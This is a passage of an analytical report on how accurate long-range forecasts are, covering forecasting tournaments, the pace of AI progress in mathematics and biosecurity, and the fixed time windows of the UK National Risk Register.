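|---|---|---|
| Brier score on hard questions | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Brier score on easy questions | 0.04 | 0.10 |
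| Share of questions that are hard | 90% | 20% |
| Average Brier score | 0.139 | 0.124 |

Forecasts of both types get worse with distance, yet the average improves because the mix of questions changes. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

The last column of the PredictionBook table supports this explanation. It shows the expected score, which is what the same probabilities would have earned with perfect calibration. More confident forecasts have lower expected scores. A calibrated forecast of 90%, for example, scores 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.81 the other time, for an average of 0.09, while a calibrated forecast of 80% averages 0.16. From the shortest range to the longest, the expected score fell by 0.020 and the actual score by 0.022. People were more confident on the long-range questions, and the results largely justified their confidence.

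niplav found more direct evidence by comparing forecasts on the same question, which keeps the subject fixed. On both PredictionBook and Metaculus, a more formal forecasting site, forecasts tended to be more accurate when people made them closer to the resolution. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports the same for prediction markets and language models, although some models beat the markets further out. niplav suggests that people like to ask long-range questions about well-understood things such as population and climate, and short-range ones about elections and markets. But the correlations are weak, and niplav doubts that the choice of questions explains the whole puzzle.

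Another possible cause is that the table measures the time until a question *resolves*, which may be well before its deadline. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 40% chance of happening within six years. Forty of them happen, 30 within the first five years. If users record those outcomes promptly, the forecasts for those 30 events go into the table's rows for shorter horizons. The "over 5 years" row gets the ten late events and the 60 that never happen. That row has a Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.24 for all 100 forecasts, although the forecaster made them all on the same day and with the same skill.

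On Metaculus, users' combined forecasts were less accurate at longer horizons, with an average Brier score of 0.151 for forecasts under a year and 0.169 for the longest-range group. But niplav found almost no relation between how long a question ran and its score, so the Metaculus data don't establish how fast accuracy declines.

### Expecting too much to happen

On both sites, events happened less often than people forecast, and the gap was larger for longer horizons. A correction fitted to the PredictionBook data lowers a 60% forecast to about 55% for questions that resolve within a year, and to about 41% for those that take more than five years.

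Applying this correction to AI risk would be a mistake. For questions that take over five years, it turns any forecast below about 13% into a negative probability, and most estimates of AI catastrophe are in that range. Some of the growing gap may also come from measuring the horizon as time to resolution. In the example with 100 events, a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave each event a 40% chance, but only 14% of those in the row with the longest times happened.

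People may also find it hard to give a very low probability to a plausible-sounding event, especially one that has many years to happen. But they don't always overestimate. Tetlock's forecasters overestimated proliferation over 25 years by about six percentage points and underestimated border changes by about three. Because Tetlock and colleagues scored every forecast at a fixed deadline, early resolution can't explain either error.

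Rewards for accuracy may also distort forecasts. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) compares events with fixed timing to events whose timing can vary. Poor calibration added 0.0023 to the Brier score for the fixed events and about 0.011 for the variable ones. The square roots of these figures give typical gaps of about 5 and 10 percentage points between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The paper links the difference to people's preference for earlier rewards. If a question closes early only when the event happens, someone who wants points soon may have a reason to overstate its chance. A question about AI catastrophe "by 2100" also has variable timing, but points probably motivate few of the people who forecast extinction.

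### How little evidence there is beyond ten years

The longest-range forecast in niplav's PredictionBook data resolved after just over ten years, and the longest on Metaculus after less than four. Kott and Perconti (2018) write in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* that assessments of long-term technology forecasts are almost non-existent. They cite a study by Fye and colleagues in which about 38–39% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at 11 years or more. They also mention a set of predictions in which 13 of 18 came true, so the success rate depends heavily on which forecasts someone checks.

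A success rate is also hard to interpret without stated probabilities. Forecasters who got 14% of their predictions right were badly overconfident if they had been 90% sure of each one, but perfectly calibrated if they had given each one a 14% chance. Muehlhauser found that old long-range forecasts rarely included probabilities, and that many were too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a computer that could beat the world chess champion but do nothing else would count.

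Muehlhauser also checked a popular claim, made by Tetlock himself, that expert accuracy declined toward chance five years out. Accuracy did decline, but short-term and long-term scores differed less than Muehlhauser had expected. The 25-year results on proliferation are further evidence against a general sharp drop in accuracy at five years.

Extending a curve into untested decades can't show how well anyone can forecast 2100, because the result depends too much on the choice of curve. Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to their scores and projected that border forecasts would be no better than answering 50% to everything just after 50 years, while proliferation experts would still beat that standard after 100. But their curve eventually approaches a Brier score of 1, which would require forecasters to be certain and wrong every time. niplav instead used curves that level off at 0.25,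 the score for always answering 50%. Two such curves, fitted to the same Metaculus forecasts, put the limit of foresight at 3.6 years and at about 75 days.

AI might provide a faster test. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a way to score AI forecasters on questions whose outcomes are already known, giving them only archived sources from before the outcome. In principle, researchers could ask a model to forecast 2025 from documents available in 2000. They would need to be sure that the model hadn't learned the answers in training, which is difficult for any system trained on recent text.

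### Slow change, rare events and new technology

Forecasts lose accuracy at different rates depending on what they predict. In a comment on *How feasible is long range forecasting?*, a former prediction-market trader points out that the Sun will almost certainly exist in ten years, while nobody can predict how a coin tossed then will land.

Forecasts of slow-moving variables tend to stay accurate longest because the variables' current values remain good predictors of their future ones. If the correlation between current and future values shrinks by 2% a year, 60% of it is left after 25 years, compared with less than half a percent if it shrinks by 20% a year. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 was only about 4% too high, but it overstated the growth since 1975 by about a tenth. Poast warns in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that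 population forecasts over decades are notoriously difficult.

Long-range forecasts can be easier than short-range ones if a system settles down. niplav's example is a double pendulum, which swings chaotically at first but hangs straight down an hour later. In politics, Daniel Treisman found that the effect of economic development on democratisation is easier to predict in the long run. Treisman calls the underlying property causal regularity, and expects expertise to help most when the regularities are real but not obvious. For example, specialists know which materials, skills and motives a country needs to build a nuclear bomb. They have less to learn about border changes, which can happen in many unrelated ways.

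Accuracy scores for rare events can worsen over longer horizons even when the forecaster knows just as much. Suppose a forecaster knows that a disaster has a constant hazard of exactly 1% a year. The expected Brier score is 0.02 over two years and 0.17 over 25. It reaches its worst value, 0.25, at about 69 years, when the disaster has an even chance of having happened. Over 300 years it falls to 0.05, because by then the disaster is almost certain to have happened. These changes come entirely from the rising cumulative probability of the disaster.

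Nobody knows the hazard of a rare disaster, and a long quiet period reveals little about it. In 1997 Tetlock asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation experts gave 5% within ten years and generalists gave 13%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. But even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there was a 28% chance of no attack in the next 25 years. If an attack had happened by 2007, the generalists would have scored better, with an average Brier score of 0.73 against 0.85. The two groups gave almost the same answer for 2097, about 40%, so knowing which group did better by 2022 doesn't help in judging the risk by 2097.

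Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for such questions because it penalizes forecasters more heavily for giving a low probability to a catastrophe that then happens. If the catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score only about a fifth worse than one who gave it 10%, but a log score twice as bad. Under either score, this difference appears only after a catastrophe.

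Technological change may be the hardest to forecast at long range, because later inventions depend on earlier ones that don't exist yet. A forecaster's categories can also become outdated before the deadline. Forecasts of AI risk face these difficulties and must also predict rare events, and AI has repeatedly surprised forecasters over much shorter periods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that good calibration on short, well-specified AI questions may not carry over to long, vague ones.

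### Less weight or more precaution

Some people conclude from poor long-range accuracy that distant risks deserve less weight, because nobody can estimate them well. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* compares the long-range forecasts in one tournament to opinion polls, which measure what people believe but have little predictive value. Others conclude that wider uncertainty leaves more room for extreme outcomes, so distant risks call for more precaution.

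The argument for giving unreliable forecasts less weight depends on having a low estimate to fall back on, because discounting a forecast means moving it towards what one would have believed without it. If that prior belief is 1% and the forecast gets a weight of 30%, a forecast of 20% falls to 6.7%, but a forecast of 0.1% rises to 0.73%. Unreliability is therefore a reason to lower high estimates and to raise very low ones. History provides a reasonable starting point for border changes but not for AI catastrophe, and the sceptics and concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' experiment disagreed about what that starting point should be.

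Forecasters who estimate a probability poorly can also still understand the causes involved. Poast cites the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to large-scale war. The prediction looks wrong, but Mearsheimer had assumed that NATO would dissolve, and it expanded instead. Similarly, an expert may not know whether the chance of losing control of AI by 2060 is 2% or 20%, but still have good reason to think that a particular safeguard would halve it. Giving the risk less weight because the estimate is poor would waste that knowledge.

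The argument for precaution also has a gap, because uncertainty about a probability doesn't automatically increase the expected harm. If a catastrophe of fixed size has either a 1% or a 19% chance, and both are equally plausible, the expected loss is the same as with a confident estimate of 10%. Over long horizons, uncertainty can even reduce the overall chance of catastrophe. A known risk of 1% a year gives a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century. A risk that is equally likely to be zero or 2% a year has the same average but gives only a 43% chance, because doubling the annual risk from 1% to 2% raises the chance over a century only from 63% to 87%.

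Uncertainty increases expected harm when the true risk could exceed the best guess by more than it could fall below it. Suppose an expert's best guess for the probability of a disaster is 0.1%, but the truth is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The average is 0.37%, nearly four times the best guess. The same applies to the size of a disaster. Tetlock and colleagues mention the possibility that another world war could kill ten or a hundred times as many people as the Second World War, which an estimate based on a typical war would leave out. The case for precaution is strongest when this asymmetry is large and the worst outcomes are irreversible.

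Precautions must also work without causing comparable harm. If nobody can forecast AI in 2060, it is also hard to forecast how a law passed today will affect it. This favours measures that would help in many futures, or that governments can easily undo, over expensive ones designed for a single scenario.

Giving distant risks less weight for now is much more reasonable if better forecasts will arrive in time to act on them. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters would have gained very little accuracy by waiting from 375 days to 125 days before a question closed. A forecast of an AI disaster that becomes reliable only in the final year comes too late for any government whose planning horizon is longer than a year.

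## How forecasts of AI progress have fared and what they say about distant risks

AI changes much faster than the borders and nuclear arsenals in Tetlock's long-range questions. Forecasters have more often predicted AI advances too late than too early.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending about a month before ChatGPT's release. The institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, with deadlines ranging from less than two years away to 2100. Participants explained their reasoning, debated in teams, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others.

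The median domain expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 6% chance that humans would go extinct by then. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the forecasts did on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability each group had given to the result AI achieved.

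| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition-style mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by roughly 65 to 1, the product of the ratios between the two columns. But all four results depended on language models improving faster than people expected. If we treat them as a single surprise, the averages favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

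Experts may also have forecast AI progress better than superforecasters partly because they are more optimistic about technology in general. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts overestimated it more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, so the climate results don't prove that shared optimism explains how both groups did, but they are a reason not to conclude from four AI questions that experts are better forecasters.

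Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still didn't beat the trend rule.

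The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. They would be a poor guide to new risks, because a forecaster who always assumed no change would never list a risk that hadn't already happened. That forecaster would have scored perfectly on questions about disasters that didn't occur, but would have given AI no chance of winning an Olympiad gold.

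### Mathematics arrived decades early

The largest known error in a survey of AI researchers was about AI's progress in mathematics. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, and a 50% chance that it would be able to solve long-standing open problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. No task had a later date. The researchers expected AI to be able to wire a new house ten years before it could solve such problems.

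AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in just under three years. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each of seven problems in 2000, and six were still open. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. The question was roughly 90 years old, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). OpenAI's mathematicians directed the 10,000 AI agents that found the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the six. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician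 just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

Under a constant hazard, a 50% chance of success within the 27 years to 2050 implies about a 7% chance within the first three, by 2026. A success with a 7% chance isn't astonishing by itself, but it fits the tournament's results, in which AI also did things that forecasters had considered unlikely.

Later forecasts put the date earlier, though they are harder to score. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives medians of 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters. These are not necessarily another large underestimate, because the question counts a problem as solved only when Clay accepts the solution. Clay requires publication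 in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. If a journal published OpenAI's proof at the start of 2027, Clay could accept it in 2029. Clay took seven years to accept the only earlier solution to a Millennium problem, for the Poincaré conjecture, and a similar delay would push the decision to 2034. A panellist who correctly expected AI to find a proof in 2026 might therefore still have said 20% for 2030.

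Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, gave a 40% chance by 2030 but only 2% by 2027 because of the two-year rule. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. Hassabis's timing was right to within a few months, although a competitor solved one first. The historical record gave much less reason to expect this, since people had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. One accurate prediction doesn't show that company leaders are reliable forecasters, because they make many predictions and benefit from optimistic ones.

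Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had only 17 forecasters, and their median date was December 2035. A solution counts only if an AI system produces it independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might fail this test because a mathematician worked on it with Claude, but it would easily meet the panel's standard of substantial help. Forecasters who seem to disagree by years about a capability may partly be using different criteria for what counts.

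### Forecasts one year ahead

Forecasts made only a year ahead have been much closer to what happened. The AI Digest, which explains AI trends, asked people to predict AI's progress during 2025, and 421 responded. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with the organisers.

| Question | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
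| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

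The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than expected, equivalent to about five months of progress at the 2025 pace. The forecast for Millennium problems was off by about 24 years.

Some of this success depended on when people answered. Two starting values rose during the survey because OpenAI announced a new model, o3. The median forecast for FrontierMath was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. A single new model changed what people expected of the coming year, which is a reason to doubt forecasts for 2050.

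Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, which they expected to climb almost to the benchmark's practical limit. They also expected public concern about technology to rise about fivefold, but it barely changed. They underestimated revenue by nearly half. The starting figure was partly out of date, but even from a corrected figure, the two- to threefold growth many of them expected would have given at most about $19 billion.

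The AI Digest asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. All three levels rose, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Three questions are a very small sample, but the worst forecast was for CBRN threats, the category most often connected with mass casualties.

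The 421 respondents weren't typical. Most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These enthusiasts may have forecast well because AI advanced quickly in 2025.

In Wave 8 of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, participants forecast the longest 80% time horizon any AI would reach by the end of the year. This is METR's measure of the length of tasks an AI can complete with 80% reliability. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. The Institute points out that this was already within the range of the median forecasts, with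 more than seven months to go. Most of the expected gain for the year had come within three weeks of the survey opening. Some panellists may have seen the new result before answering.

The panel also now expects AI to have a larger impact. The Institute asked panellists in mid-2025, and again in Wave 8, to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Assuming AGI arrives this century, superforecasters now expect it slightly earlier than experts, with a median of 2047 compared with 2050. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than experts did. The two sets of superforecasters aren't identical, but the 2022 result is no longer a reliable guide to which group expects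 slower progress.

### How a long-term risk ends up in a short window

An error of 24 years matters most to an institution that sorts risks by date. Suppose an official in late 2023 used the researchers' forecasts, from the best survey available at the time, to divide AI risks into near-term and long-term lists. Any danger that required AI to solve famous open problems in mathematics would have gone on the long-term list, dated 2050. If the office reviewed that list every five years, the next review would fall in late 2028, about two years after the capability arrived.

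More frequent reviews would have prevented much of this. By late 2025, AI had won gold at the Olympiad and the panel put the chance of Clay recognising a solution by 2030 at 20%. An official who checked every year would have had good reason to move the risk to a five-year list before the proof appeared. How far ahead to assess and how often to review are separate choices, and a short assessment window is much more dangerous when reviews are rare.

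Sorting by the median date was also a mistake, because it ignores the chance of an early arrival. At a constant hazard, a capability with an even chance of arriving within 27 years has about a 5% chance of arriving within two. If a catastrophe then had a 10% chance of following immediately, the chance of one within those two years would be about 0.5%. Many governments would want to know about a risk of that size, but an official who recorded only "2050" beside it would have treated it as zero.

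This doesn't justify moving every long-term risk onto the short-term list. If the same official had trusted the tournament's carbon capture forecasts, they would have prepared for 30 to 60 times the actual amount. The early arrival of an AI capability also doesn't establish when, or whether, the harm will follow.

### A test passed early and a trial that disappointed

Research on biological weapons gives the clearest example of a capability arriving before experts expected it. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) studied how large language models (LLMs) might change the danger of an epidemic. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the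 best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting virology experiments.

Most participants expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The participants had estimated that AI at this level would make the danger in 2028 five times as high.

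The answers imply that the experts thought the capability was unlikely to arrive in time. The overall risk of 0.3% is an average of the risk with the capability, 1.5%, and the risk without it, weighted by how likely each case is. Since the risk without it can't be below zero, the capability could have had at most a 20% chance of arriving in time. This limit is rough, because the medians may come from different people.

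When a capability arrives early, there is also less time to put protections in place. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from tricking models into ignoring their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Such laws take years to pass. The experts' forecasts implied that a government could have them in place by 2030 and still be on time, but according to the test, that would be too late.

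But an LLM that does well on a written test may not help a beginner in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks and the necessary materials to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and others to use LLMs as well, including some models without their usual biosecurity safeguards. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes what 77 forecasters expected.

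The median forecaster predicted that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the LLM group would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest for the LLM group, predicting 16%, while virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, predicted 40%. The forecasters overestimated how much AI would help, whereas forecasts for the virology test a few months before had underestimated AI.

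The trial makes an effect as large as the forecasters expected very unlikely, but it can't show that LLMs were useless. The percentages correspond to about five people succeeding in one group and four in the other, and we calculate that the data can't rule out an increase of around six percentage points, which would nearly double the success rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later models might help more.

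After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The study counted outbreaks that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The forecasters said they would raise the probability to 0.7% if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from LLMs.

The starting figure of 0.3% is odd, because these forecasters answered after o3 had matched the virologists, and the earlier study suggests a figure nearer 1.5% in that case. Different people took part, and nearly 40% of them were superforecasters, which may explain some of the difference. Forecasters may also see AI passing the test as a warning sign when the question is hypothetical, but less so once AI has passed and no epidemic has followed. If so, experts may say they will pay more attention at some future milestone and then not do it.

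### Whether short-range accuracy shows whom to trust about 2100

The Institute found that tournament forecasters who were accurate about the near term did not share a view of the distant future. Correlations between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

These results give no grounds for dismissing either the sceptics or the participants who gave AI catastrophe a high probability as bad forecasters. Superforecasters' good record in other tournaments is weak support for their lower estimates, since they were no more accurate than the experts in this one.

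Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected such machines later (p = 0.39). Epoch AI explains that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters.

Accuracy and good long-range judgement could still be related despite a correlation near zero. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 or larger to be distinguishable from zero, and luck in the scores makes a real correlation look smaller. If lasting skill explained a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores and luck explained the rest, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15. Luck could easily have explained that much, since there were only 38 questions, many on related subjects. The scores also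 combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices, carbon capture and nuclear weapons, so someone with excellent judgement only about AI might have had an average score.

More questions of the same kind might not help. A comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes a finding that the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. Two people who give identical forecasts for 2025 get identical scores, however much they disagree about 2100. Their accuracy can differ only on questions they answer differently, like the best cruxes in the later adversarial collaboration.

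The participants were also unusual. According to comments on the same post, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were especially open to strange ideas. Another noted that several standout forecasters in a different contest gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the sample was tiny and that the forecasters belonged to overlapping communities.

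We think the AI results deserve somewhat more weight than the overall correlation when the question is about AI. Forecasters who gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance underestimated how fast AI was improving, and should probably expect dangerous capabilities sooner than they did in 2022. It is less clear how much this should raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100. A sceptic who always expected powerful AI by 2060, and thinks people will control it, can accept an earlier date and barely change that estimate.

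### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

The 2022 tournament therefore asked participants to predict other participants' forecasts as well as give their own. The Institute calls accuracy on this task intersubjective accuracy, and could measure it as soon as the forecasts were in. It paid bonuses to participants who both predicted others' views well and wrote persuasive reasons for their own. The hope is that people who understand the evidence and each side's arguments will also understand what others conclude from them.

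Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Those most worried about AI tended to overestimate others' long-range forecasts of AI risk. These patterns alone don't show that the lower estimates are more trustworthy.

An obvious objection is that the method rewards participants for knowing what others think, even when the others are wrong. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and it won gold that year. A participant who predicted the 2.3% figure would have earned a perfect mark for intersubjective accuracy, and knowing that gold was more likely would not have helped on this task.

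People can also predict others' forecasts well by holding typical views, because most people assume others think somewhat as they do. Suppose the group's median for extinction is 1%, and everyone guesses a number halfway between the median and their own forecast. Someone who believes 21% guesses 11% and is wrong by ten points. Someone who believes 0.01% guesses about 0.5% and is wrong by half a point, despite being further from the median in relative terms. Scoring by the gap in percentage points would make people with low estimates look more perceptive. If the score used ratios, and people guessed halfway on a ratio scale, the person at 0.01% would do worse than the person at 21%. The link between intersubjective accuracy and low risk estimates could therefore come partly from the scoring rule.

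A group's median forecast is often better than an individual's. On the resolved questions, the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant, so someone who could predict the median had a better forecast than most participants' own. The median is more accurate when individual errors point in different directions and cancel out, so it doesn't help when everyone makes the same error, as both groups did with AI. Shared errors are most likely on subjects with no precedent.

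The panel's AGI question also depends on other people's opinions, but this is less of a problem because forecasters are predicting what panellists will think after seeing the systems. Forecasters in the tournament were predicting what people thought in 2022 about events that hadn't happened yet.

The Institute can properly test intersubjective accuracy when the tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. It can then check whether the people who best predicted others' views in 2022 also better predicted events eight years ahead. One of the questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

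## The time windows of government risk registers and where they place AI

Governments have to choose which risks to plan for before they know which forecasters were right, and many use an official list with a fixed assessment window. In the UK this list is the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The UK Government published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July. It contains 95 risks, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), including pandemics, floods, terrorist attacks and a national power cut, but it has no separate entry for AI.

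### How the UK register scores a risk

To score a risk, the department responsible for it first describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) defines as the worst plausible version of the risk once highly unlikely variations are set aside. The department then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within a time window, which is two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, and five years for all others, such as accidents and severe weather.

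For accidents and natural hazards, departments base the estimate on data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and also express the result as a percentage. The percentage determines a likelihood score from 1 to 5. In this table, we added the yearly chance that each band implies, assuming a constant hazard.

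| Likelihood score | Chance within the window | Yearly chance, two-year window | Yearly chance, five-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.04% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.1–0.5% | 0.04–0.2% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.2–1% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 2.5–13% | 1–5.6% |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 13% | Over 5.6% |

The department also scores the scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combines the seven scores into one. Experts from inside and outside government challenge the figures. The government then plots the risk on a grid of likelihood against impact.

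For example, the 2026 register includes a pandemic in which an unknown pathogen, or "disease X", makes up to half the population ill. The government gives it a likelihood of 4 and the maximum impact score of 5. Over a five-year window, a likelihood of 4 implies that such a pandemic happens on average once every 18 to 98 years, so the likelihood bands are very wide.

The impact scale would be a bigger problem for extreme AI risks, because its top score is 5. In 2026 the government raised the failure of water infrastructure to a 5, the same score as the pandemic. An AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity could not score any higher. Some experts believe the worst outcomes of AI would be thousands of times as harmful as a long water outage, but the grid could not show that difference. The department may exclude those outcomes even earlier, when it writes the scenario, under the rule about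 highly unlikely variations.

### The same hazard in two different bands

Suppose a serious accident and a serious cyber attack each have a 6% chance of happening in any year. Over five years, the accident has a 27% chance (1 − 0.94⁵) of happening at least once, which gives it a likelihood score of 5. Over two years, the attack has a 12% chance (1 − 0.94²), which gives it a 4. A planner looking at the grid would think the accident was more likely.

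The same hazard often gets a higher likelihood score as an accident than as an attack, because the time window for accidents is longer. Each band on the likelihood scale covers a fivefold range, and the longer window is two and a half times as long as the shorter one. If yearly chances were spread evenly over the scale, a little more than half of all hazards would score one point higher as accidents.

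The same forecast of an AI-related danger can also get different scores over different windows. The median expert in Williams, Righetti and colleagues' biosecurity study gave a 0.3% chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 0.6% over two years and 1.5% over five. An epidemic started by terrorists would therefore score 2 over the two-year window, while one started by a laboratory accident would score 3 over the five-year window, even if both were equally likely in any given year and killed the same number of people.

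The government has a reason for each window. Its guide says that malicious threats can change much more quickly, and the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* explains that officials can assess non-malicious risks with confidence over a longer period. These are good reasons to forecast some risks further ahead than others, but they don't justify plotting the results on one axis, particularly when the Cabinet Office presents the shared scale as a tool for "like-for-like comparison".

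The simplest fix would be to convert every likelihood into a yearly chance before scoring it, which would require no new forecasts. A yearly average could still mislead if the hazard were rising steeply within the window, so publishing the chance for each year separately would be better for fast-changing risks.

### AI's place since 2023

The present arrangement dates from the 2023 register. The government lengthened the window for non-malicious risks to five years and left the window for malicious risks at two. It also restricted the register to acute risks, which need an emergency response, and removed chronic ones.

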